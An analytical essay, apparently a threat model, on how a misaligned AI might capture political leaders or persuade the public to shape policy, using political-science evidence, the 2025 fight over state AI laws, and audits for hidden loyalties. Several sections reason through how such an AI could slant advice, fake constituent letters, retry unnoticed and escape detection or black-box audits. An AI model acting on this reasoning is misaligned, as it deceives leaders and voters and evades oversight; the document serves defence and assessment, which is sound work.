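The groups differ only on policies B and C. Support among the poor is 30 percent for B and 70 percent for C, but the two policies are equally likely to be adopted. If a researcher looks only at these two policies, the poor appear to have no influence, and by the same reasoning neither do the rich.

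In the real data, the affluent appeared to have influence, because proposals they liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support. Enns generated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had an equal influence of 0.164. On these datasets, Gilens's method estimated influence at −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. When Enns adjusted the real data for the difference in passage rates, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

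This doesn't establish that the poor have influence either, because a corrected method still estimated their influence at 0.31 when Enns simulated a world in which only the affluent mattered. For the model with all three influences, Gilens and Page assumed that 17 percent of the overlap between the two groups' measured opinions came from shared survey error, which reduced the correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns found that the results depend heavily on this figure and thinks it is too high.

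Enns therefore treats the public as a single group, whose views differ enough from those of interest groups to allow a comparison. On a common scale, the estimated effect on policy is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership, such as unions. The first two are statistically indistinguishable. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns agreed that the very rich probably have far more influence, but said these data cannot measure it.

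Public opinion therefore probably matters, but other factors largely determine whether a policy is adopted. In Branham and colleagues' figures, the government adopted 24 percent of the policy changes that majorities of poor, middle-income and rich people all opposed, and 40 percent of those that all three favoured. Even if opinion caused that whole difference, an AI that moved majorities of all three groups from opposing a policy to supporting it would raise its chance of adoption by only 16 percentage points.

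### Lobbying and the status quo

Lobbying often fails too. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues on which a random sample of Washington lobbyists were working. Choosing issues this way avoids the bias of studying only famous fights. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

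Baumgartner and colleagues attribute much of this to the advantages of defending the status quo. People who want a change must first get busy officials to pay attention to it, and defenders need only one veto player on their side to block it. Defenders can also raise doubts about a proposal by warning of drawbacks that nobody has experienced yet, while everyone already knows how to live with the current policy.

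Money may matter more than its weak link to success suggests. Current policy already reflects earlier victories, so a powerful industry may have little left to ask for. According to an older figure in Boston Review, business organisations accounted for 72 percent of Washington lobbying spending, and unions for 1 percent. Money may also affect which proposals anyone considers. One commenter on Gelman's blog suspects that nothing reaches the political agenda without support from some faction of the richest 1 percent. This is a guess, but Gilens's data could not rule it out, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals already under discussion.

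### Experiments on politicians

A few researchers have avoided the problem of correlated opinions by choosing at random which politicians to approach. The clearest success comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), in which Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the second, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

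Briefing 100 mayors would thus change policy in about ten towns, which is a large effect for one meeting. But the evidence was true, and reminder letters are cheap, legal, good for the town's budget and easy for a mayor to introduce without much help. A mayor would presumably be slower to accept a policy that made enemies. The experiment is therefore a better guide to whether an AI could win support for a small, sensible-looking policy than to whether it could persuade a president to dismantle a regulator.

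The first obstacle in lobbying is often getting a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group described them to some offices as constituents and to others as donors. Senior officials, including members of Congress, attended three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment measured access, not votes, so it doesn't show that donors got what they asked for. An AI system that a politician's office already uses would not have to request a meeting.

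Access may achieve little on its own. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports no detectable effect of lobbying on legislators in any of four field experiments in two US state legislatures. Such experiments can easily miss moderate effects, because legislatures are small. If lobbyists approach 50 of 100 legislators and half of the other 50 support the bill, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. An effect as large as the one on the Brazilian mayors would probably go unnoticed in any single experiment of that size, though combining several would make it easier to detect.

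Pressure from constituents has had clearer effects. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters about a tax rebate and sent some legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted.

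The New Mexico result is good evidence that public opinion can affect votes, because the legislators who were told their constituents' views were chosen at random. It also suggests that politicians often don't know what their voters think. An AI that summarises constituents' letters, or writes fake ones, could therefore influence a legislator by misrepresenting public opinion without changing it. An office can guard against this by checking some letters by hand and commissioning an occasional poll.

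### The fight over state AI laws

American states have passed many AI laws while Congress has passed few, and parts of the industry want Congress to override the state laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers could not reasonably follow 50 sets of rules, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to keep the clause. The industry was succeeding at this point, partly because few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said that she had not known the clause was there and would have opposed it.

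By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ten-year ban, along with child-safety groups and musicians who feared losing protection against AI copies of their voices. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

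Many powerful people wanted the same outcome as the public, so this may not have been a victory for public opinion. Governors had their own authority to protect and might have won even if voters had not cared, so the case has the same problem as Gilens and Page's data. The 99–1 count also exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the clause once it was clearly going to fail. And the opponents were defending the status quo, which was easier than passing a new law.

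The industry's allies tried again that autumn, hoping to add an override to the annual defence bill. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 57 percent of respondents opposed the override and 19 percent supported it. Congressional leaders left the override out of the bill in December. Meanwhile, investors and technology executives had launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections, so they were no longer relying on lobbying alone.

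President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the government considered too burdensome. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, had pushed for a federal override. In this case elites prevailed over the public with the help of one well-placed adviser, after months of lobbying in Congress had failed.

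The executive order was only a partial victory, because it could not repeal state laws. About a week later, New York's governor signed a new law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In late 2026, a general federal override still existed only in draft bills. Voters and state officials had kept Congress from taking away the states' powers, but the administration could still make those powers harder for states to use.

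### When each route tends to work

These studies and the fight over state laws suggest a rough guide for judging a particular issue.

| | The AI wants a change | The AI wants to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and easy to understand | Public support helps but is rarely enough, so the AI probably needs powerful allies too | Public opposition can be enough, especially if some powerful people share it |
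| Obscure and technical | Influence over the few people who draft the text matters most | Influence over one official who can delay the proposal may be enough |

The lower-right case is the easiest for an AI to exploit and needs protection first. For example, a technical standard for testing AI models may depend on one committee, and most voters will never hear of the standard. If the committee fails to finish its work, there may be no vote for anyone to notice.

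An assessor can judge how visible an issue is by asking a sample of voters whether they have heard of the proposal before asking what they think of it. Many of the 57 percent who opposed the override may have first heard of it from the pollster, and those people would put little pressure on a senator. The assessor can judge how technical the issue is by counting the officials who could explain what the proposal's text does without help from a company or an AI.

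An issue can also become more visible quickly. The clause on state AI laws drew limited attention when the House passed it, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously 40 days later. A waiting period between publishing a bill's final text and voting on it therefore protects against a captured drafter, if somebody outside the drafting team reads the text.

The guide may need revising after an election. The political scientist Agustin Markarian finds that which groups get their preferred policies depends on which party governs (in Grossmann 2026, *Which groups win policy under each party?*). A group of voters that could block a proposal under one government may have much less influence under the next, even if its opinions stay the same.

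## Whether voters follow a captured leader

A captured leader may change public opinion without the AI persuading any voters itself. In cue-taking, voters adopt a position because a leader or party they support has adopted it. If a president who has always defended human approval of AI decisions in the power grid starts to call it wasteful, many of the president's supporters may come to agree. The AI then gets some of the benefits of mass persuasion without further effort. Public support matters most when the AI's aim needs public consent, as in a referendum, or when voters could put pressure on legislators.

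### Following without being given reasons

Supporters usually agree with their leader, but this may be because they adopt the leader's views or because they picked a leader who already shared theirs. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that interviewed the same people several times. If voters choose candidates by policy, those who learn that their candidate disagrees with them should become less supportive. Lenz found that they more often kept supporting the candidate and changed their view of the policy.

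Such surveys cannot show why people changed their minds, because politicians usually give reasons along with their positions. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) gives the example of Democrats who adopted Jimmy Carter's position on unemployment insurance after watching his debates with Gerald Ford. Carter's arguments may have convinced them, or they may have trusted his judgment. A captured leader can move voters who trust his or her judgment just by announcing a position, but can move voters who need convincing only on policies that he or she can defend.

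Broockman and Butler tested whether voters follow their leaders by working with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state, who sent voters official letters with randomly assigned content. Letters that took a position did so on issues where the voter had not previously agreed with the legislator. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers phoned the voters for a seemingly unrelated survey. In the first experiment, which involved one legislator, voters who were sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than voters who were sent none.

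The second experiment, with the other seven legislators, covered 17 issues, including the minimum wage and marijuana. Some voters got a letter that took no position, others a bare statement of the legislator's position, and others the same statement with a longer argument. The bare statement moved opinion 3.9 points toward the legislator on a 100-point scale. The longer letter moved it 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the effect of the bare statement. Voters thought no less of legislators who took positions those voters had opposed, and the data rule out a drop in approval of more than about 3 points.

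These effects are small, but few voters seem to have taken in the message. The letters raised the share who could correctly name the legislator's position by only 11 to 14 points. Butler expected larger effects for more prominent officials such as a president, according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). But many voters already dislike the president, while few have strong feelings about a state legislator.

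### A president on both sides of an issue

Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used his real statements to test whether his supporters would follow him in either direction. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, Barber and Pope randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups. Before giving their own views, one group heard his liberal statements, such as his support for a minimum wage above $10, another heard his conservative statements, and the third heard nothing about his position.

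Many people moved toward whichever position they heard. Those who moved most were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, people who called themselves conservative. An AI that captured a leader would need voters to respond in much this way, because the leader's new policy might contradict what the party has long stood for.

People who care about an issue are only a little harder to move. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues, then asked for their opinions some weeks later, with or without a statement of Trump's position. On a scale from −1 to 1, Republicans who were told that Trump held the liberal position moved 0.32 toward it if they did not care about the issue at all, and 0.22 if they cared very much. When he took the conservative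 position, those who cared most moved furthest.

Both experiments measured answers given just after people heard what Trump thought. Some respondents may have been expressing loyalty to him without changing their minds, and others might have gone back to their old view within a week.

### Reversals in Denmark and Finland

Real reversals are better evidence, but researchers have seldom questioned the same people beforehand. After the 2008 financial crisis, the political scientist Rune Slothuus guessed that Danish parties would have to cut welfare. He and Martin Bisgaard asked a panel of citizens about several possible cuts before any party proposed them. Parties later proposed two of these cuts. Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the average support for the cuts among voters of the parties that changed course, on a scale from 0 to 1.

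| Reform | Voters of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the maximum period of unemployment benefits to two years (2010) | Liberal Party and Danish People's Party | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Abolishing a popular early retirement scheme (2011) | Liberal Party | 0.69 | 0.87 |

*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) estimates that when a party changed its position, its voters' opinions shifted by around 15 points compared with those of similar people whose party had not moved. It describes this effect as durable. Other parties' voters kept their opinions. The effect of a single conversation with an AI, by contrast, mostly fades within months. A party's effect may last longer because the party keeps repeating its position.

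The averages were above the middle of the scale before either reversal, so many of these voters already leaned toward the cuts. But Slothuus and Bisgaard found that the parties also turned opponents of the cuts into supporters. Despite agreement on the policy, the prime minister's coalition narrowly lost the election in September 2011.

In December 2020, Finland's centre-left government decided to phase out a benefit that let older workers who lost their jobs keep an income-based allowance until they retired. The decision went against the views of many left-wing voters. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025) surveyed 2,106 people in September 2020 and 1,701 of them again in February 2021. Support for the phase-out rose by 17 to 22 percentage points among voters of each governing party except the Left Alliance, where it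 rose by 6.

In an analysis that followed each person over time, support rose among opposition voters too, by 4.3 percent of the scale's range, compared with 13.3 percent among government voters. If the two groups were equally large, average support rose by 8.8 percent of the range.

Only the 9-point difference between the camps is good evidence that voters followed their own parties. One large opposition party had supported the cut all along, and the second survey told people that parliament had approved it, which may have led some in both camps to accept it as settled. The analysis also left out people who changed party, possibly including those angriest about the cut. But only 30 respondents moved from a governing party to the opposition, and 15 moved the other way.

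### When voters do not follow

A captured leader's supporters can still be receptive to arguments against the leader's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages on 24 issues. According to MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. For example, some Trump voters read about a Senate report finding that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

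The leader's position often had a larger effect than the argument, but the argument worked about equally well whether or not people knew their leader disagreed. Suppose a leader's endorsement raises support among followers by 8 points and a counter-argument lowers it by 5. Support among followers who encounter both would rise by about 3 points. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the results.

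Outside an experiment, many supporters will hear the leader and never see the counter-argument, which is a particular problem when the policy is obscure. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. A leader's endorsement may therefore influence voters most on technical questions about AI, where they know least. Clear, independent descriptions of a proposal would probably protect voters better than appeals to think critically.

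On some issues, even a party's own voters do not readily follow its lead. *Do voters follow?* tracked opinion in Norway before, during and after the government's hotly debated 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party positions had a modest effect on opinion as the issue became prominent, but when a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow.

Self-interest may also limit how far voters follow a leader, though the evidence is mixed. In Finland, employed people aged 55 to 63, who had the most at stake in the benefit cut, changed their views about as much as everyone else. But Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over Pocketbook* found that party cues did not lead people to go against their own interests, even though the cues were as powerful overall as in earlier research. A captured leader might easily persuade supporters to accept an abstract change in who approves AI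 decisions, but have more trouble with a plan that would eliminate their jobs.

A leader's opponents may also move in the opposite direction. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of messages about COVID-19, found that endorsements by partisan figures often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement polarised responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people.

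### How far national opinion moves

Suppose a country has 5 million voters and 40 percent of them support the leader. If 15 percent of those supporters (300,000 people) switch from opposing a policy to favouring it, national support for the policy rises by 6 points (0.40 × 0.15). A public that was against the policy by 56 to 44 would now be evenly split.

Persuading as many people through chatbot conversations would be far harder. If one conversation in 20 changes an opinion, it would take 6 million conversations, more than one for every voter. At an estimated $48 to $74 per changed opinion, they would cost $14 million to $22 million.

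The 15 percent in this example is an assumption that the Danish result does not directly support. A 15-point rise in average support could mean that 15 percent of voters changed sides completely, or that everyone became slightly more favourable. With the 9-point difference found in Finland, average support across the country would rise by only 3.6 points.

The leader's opponents could cancel out the gain by turning against the policy. If they also make up 40 percent of voters and 5 percent of them turn against it, the national increase falls from 6 points to 4. If 15 percent do, it falls to zero. Even with no net change in national support, legislators from the leader's party would have less to fear from their own voters if they backed the policy, and legislators from the other party would have more reason to resist it.

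If a law needs votes from both parties, a public endorsement by the captured leader could hurt the AI's chances of getting it passed. The leader might help the AI more by staying quiet, so an assessor should not take the lack of a public campaign as evidence that the leader has no interest in a policy.

The assessor also needs to know where the leader's supporters live. A 6-point shift in national opinion may not affect whether a policy passes if the voters who changed their minds live in districts whose legislators already favour it. A smaller shift could be enough if it happens among the constituents of a few undecided legislators.

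### When the public moves first

An AI can also influence leaders by persuading the public first. Kunievsky's model of elites who shape public opinion helps show when this might work, although it doesn't include an AI with aims of its own. In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies and needs the support of at least half the public. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, and each extra percentage point of change costs more than the one before.

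Suppose a policy is worth $100 million to a leader but needs 50 percent support, and shifting opinion by 10 points costs $25 million. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, a 25-point shift costs $156 million. A leader whose policy has 40 percent support will pay for the 10 points it needs, but one whose policy has 25 percent support won't pay for 25. If AI makes persuasion 60 percent cheaper, the 25-point shift costs only $62.5 million, and the second leader will pay too.

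Suppose the leader opposes a policy that a misaligned AI wants. If 60 percent of the public favour it, the leader can still afford to bring support down to half and block it. If the AI has already raised support to 75 percent, the leader will let the policy pass, and the AI will have succeeded without capturing anyone. But cheaper persuasion would also help the leader. With the 60 percent reduction in the cost of persuasion, the leader would block the policy unless support had reached about 82 percent.

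Leaders in the model also think ahead. A single elite that may want the opposite policy next year has a reason to keep the public almost evenly divided, since a small push can then change the majority. Whenever this elite changes opinion, it moves the public toward an even split, and it does so faster when persuasion takes fewer resources. When two rival elites alternate in power, each may instead try to build a majority too large for the other to overturn, which would take 70 percent support in the first example. If persuasion becomes easy enough, either elite can overturn any majority, and both go back to keeping the public divided.

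If the public were evenly divided, mass persuasion would be more useful to a misaligned AI, because the AI would need to change fewer minds to create a majority. A captured leader's influence over supporters would also be more valuable, since a shift of 6 points could decide the outcome. In the model, a majority is enough to get a policy adopted, but real governments often don't adopt popular policies.

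When a leader and the public agree, a single poll cannot show whose opinion changed first. Governments or universities could survey the same people regularly, as Slothuus and Bisgaard did, and ask about AI policies that no party has yet proposed. If opinion shifted only after a leader's announcement, and only among that leader's supporters, the leader was probably the cause. If voters of every party had changed their views before the announcement, an assessor should look for something that reached all of them, such as a widely used AI assistant.

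## How likely each route is to be found out

An AI that slants its advice to a president or its answers to voters can fail because someone finds out. Discovery here means that someone notices what the AI is doing and recognises it as an attempt at influence. Comparing the two routes requires knowing how likely discovery is, how much it would damage the AI's plans, and whether the AI could try again after a failure.

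### Five leaders and a million conversations

Suppose an AI is trying to capture five leaders, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of discovery per year. The chance that at least one is discovered within a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Within three years it is 79 percent.

Suppose instead that the AI has a million slanted conversations with voters, and one in 100,000 leads to a report that something seemed odd. That makes ten reports on average, and the chance of no report at all is only about 1 in 22,000. But a complaint that a chatbot was unfair to a candidate reveals one answer out of a million, and developers get similar complaints about models with no hidden aims. If each report has a 1 percent chance of leading someone to recognise the pattern, ten reports give a 10 percent chance of discovery, much lower than for the five leaders. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance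 of discovery is 65 percent, which is higher than for the leaders. Which route is more likely to be discovered therefore depends on whether anyone collects the reports and looks at them together.

These figures are invented, and they assume that discoveries are independent and that the yearly chance stays the same. If the AI uses the same methods on all five leaders, and either all five attempts are discovered or none are, the chance of any discovery falls to 10 percent, but the AI loses all five leaders at once if it is discovered.

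Being able to try again can matter as much as the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If a minister ignores a slanted memo, the AI can write another the next day. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, a 30 percent chance of an exposure that ends the whole effort, and a 50 percent chance of failing unnoticed, after which the AI tries again. The AI eventually succeeds 40 percent of the time (0.2 ÷ 0.5). If the chance of exposure falls to 2 percent and the chance of success stays at 20 percent, the AI eventually succeeds 91 percent of the time (0.2 ÷ 0.22).

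### The spy in Willy Brandt's office

Günter Guillaume is probably the best-known spy to have worked beside a democratic leader. He and his wife, Christel, moved to West Germany in 1956, posing as refugees while working for the Stasi, East Germany's secret service. He rose through the Social Democratic Party in Frankfurt and got a job in the chancellery in January 1970, three months after the party's leader, Willy Brandt, became chancellor. By late 1972 he was one of Brandt's personal aides.

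In 1973 West German security officials began to suspect Guillaume, partly because old intercepted radio messages, including birthday greetings, matched his family. Brandt learned of the suspicion in May, and officials asked him to carry on as usual while they gathered proof. That summer he took Guillaume on holiday to Norway, where Guillaume handled secret messages. Police arrested Guillaume and his wife on 24 April 1974, about 11 months after the warning to Brandt and more than four years after Guillaume had entered the chancellery.

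Guillaume seems to have delivered less than his position suggests. He reported on the mood in Brandt's party and on how serious Brandt was about better relations with the East. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, later claimed that the secret messages from Norway never reached him. There is no sign that Guillaume steered Brandt's decisions, so this was spying rather than capture.

The discovery did more damage than the spying. Brandt resigned on 6 May, 12 days after the arrest. The arrest was not the only cause, because he was already politically weak and exhausted, and officials feared that Guillaume knew embarrassing things about his private life. His fall also hurt East Germany, which had gained from his policy of reconciliation. In 1972 the Stasi had bribed at least one opposition member of parliament to help him survive a vote of no confidence. An AI caught controlling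 a leader could likewise lose both its influence over that leader and a politician who was useful to it. But Brandt's successor, Helmut Schmidt, largely kept the policy toward the East, so exposing a captured leader might not undo what that leader had done.

The arrest came 11 months after the warning. Leaving a suspected spy in place to collect evidence can make sense when the main danger is a slow leak, but it makes much less sense with an AI that might be working toward a single irreversible act. A government that suspects its AI adviser should probably limit the adviser's access before investigating.

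Guillaume is famous because he was caught early. Gabriele Gast, who had worked for the Stasi since 1968, joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service as an analyst in November 1973, and was not exposed until a defector betrayed her in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Together the two spent about 21 years in government posts, so there was one discovery per 10.6 years, or roughly 9 percent a year. That is close to the figure in the example, but two hand-picked cases prove little, and any agents who were never caught would lower the rate. Influence without spying can also stay hidden for years, as Choi Soon-sil's hold over South Korea's president did.

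### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Russia's social media campaign before the 2016 US election reached far more people than any spy could, and investigators exposed it thoroughly, but only after the vote. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts in their feeds. In the eight months before the election, at least one post from the Russian accounts appeared in the feeds of 63 percent of these users, which suggests about 32 million people nationwide.

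Most respondents saw very few posts from the Russian accounts. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the final month, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

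Eady and colleagues compared the respondents' opinions before and after the campaign and found no measurable effect on their views or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain. This makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out one big enough to matter in a very close state, since Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.77. The study covers only Twitter posts, not Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. It also cannot firmly establish cause, because exposure to the posts was not random.

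Discovery may even help some campaigns. Eady and colleagues note that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction it provokes. An AI that wanted Americans to distrust their elections might gain from having its fake accounts exposed. But exposure would probably hurt an AI that wanted a particular law passed, because legislators would not want to be seen supporting the law.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

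On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two more campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operatives helped to expose themselves. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports about their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some reports took credit for events the operatives had not caused, so the reports were better evidence of who was involved than of what the campaign had achieved.

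The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. It also spread fake recordings. In one, which circulated during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

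The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The group's social media comments got few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, partly because false claims had spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But a government can deny a rumour that hasn't changed anyone's vote. The scale also gives higher scores to campaigns that people react to publicly, so a quiet campaign that changed many minds could get a low score.

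Exposure doesn't seem to stop people from trying again. Antoniuk reports evidence connecting the Russian accounts to Politology, a reported successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency. If the connection is real, part of the same network was still at work ten years after the 2016 election and three years after Prigozhin's death. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operatives used software that hid their location. Six weeks earlier, the company had banned another group of Russian accounts, which promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

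These operatives can open new accounts after a ban, but a misaligned model's campaign would end if its developer withdrew the model, unless copies were running elsewhere or the next model had the same goals.

### What changes when the influencer is an AI

A misaligned AI would have no superiors to report to, so investigators would have to find the evidence in its advice. This is hard when each piece of advice is reasonable. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to one side's claims or examine one side's ideas more harshly. Each answer is defensible on its own, and people can see the bias only by comparing many answers.

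A bias that shows up only across many answers is much easier to detect when an AI talks to the public than when it advises a leader. Suppose a neutral adviser would favour each side of an issue half the time, and a biased one favours its preferred side 55 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the usual standard of statistical significance requires about 780 answers. A popular chatbot could produce that many in minutes. A president who asks about the issue five times a week would need three years, and few people would be allowed to read the conversations.

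Security staff also protect leaders by checking who gets access to them, and rivals look for signs that someone else has too much influence over them. But these people are used to watching human advisers and might treat an AI as office equipment. They could also mistake a slanted briefing for the ordinary bias of the official who signed it. A government can make discovery more likely by keeping records of all of a leader's conversations with AI and letting a reviewer who has security clearance and doesn't report to the leader read them.

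Ordinary users rarely notice that an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to participants. Only 22.3 percent reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6 percent when the model was told to hide its intent. Participants mostly kept their choices even after learning about the persuasion. People may care more about being misled about a candidate than about a product, but the result suggests that exposing a slanted chatbot would not undo most of its earlier influence.

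Exposing the AI could do more to protect people who have not yet talked to it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that chatbots can have motives other than accuracy, and a specific warning about which way the AI had been instructed to push people. A credible discovery would let a government issue the specific warning.

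One discovery could also discredit a model everywhere. Copies of a model share the same weights, so evidence against the copy in one president's office also counts against the copies in ministries and on phones. By contrast, Guillaume's arrest did not expose Gast, because they were different people with different contacts. The shared risk gives an AI that has captured one leader a reason not to try mass persuasion as well. With the earlier figures of 41 percent for the five leaders and 10 percent for the public, an AI that used both routes would have a 47 percent chance of being discovered within a year.

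Customers may forgive a developer whose AI is caught misbehaving. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, and users noticed within hours. Its developer apologised, blamed a faulty update, and less than a week later announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Nobody showed that Grok had a hidden aim, and proof of one would presumably do the developer more harm. But a developer can describe almost any bad behaviour as a bug and release a corrected version, and a government that depends on the system has reason to accept that explanation.

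### What audits for hidden loyalties can find

A government could instead check a model for hidden aims before relying on it. Researchers test whether this works by training models to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others expressed scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. The models rarely disclosed these behaviours when asked.

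An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which used a second AI to try many prompts. For the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

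Some tools made particular secrets much easier to find. In one of the easier models, the investigator found the model's secret opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a tool that reads the model's internal activity, and in 15 with the best tools.

Rates in real audits could be higher or lower than these. The investigator was told there was something to find, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that aims researchers plant may be easier to find than aims that emerge on their own. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

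Loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances are harder still to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician in certain situations and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know which politician the loyalty served never found it using five standard ways of questioning the models. When they did know, no method succeeded more than 17 percent of the time on any model.

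Screening the training data worked better. This fits an earlier exercise described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which several teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective and the team without access failed. Governments that buy AI seldom see this data, so they could require developers to show it to independent auditors. But screening is meant to find examples that someone planted. If a model developed its goals by accident during training, there may be no suspicious examples to find.

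A clean audit should therefore reassure a government only a little. If officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit would find such an aim 58 percent of the time, a clean result should lower their estimate to about 0.4 percent.

Auditors can do better by narrowing the search. Checking whether a model gives special treatment to any of 200 national leaders would take 200,000 conversations, with 20 for each leader in each of 50 kinds of situation. A government mainly worried about its own president would need only 1,000. It should run them inside the system the president's staff use, with realistic documents, because a model that behaves well with the public may still treat a president differently.
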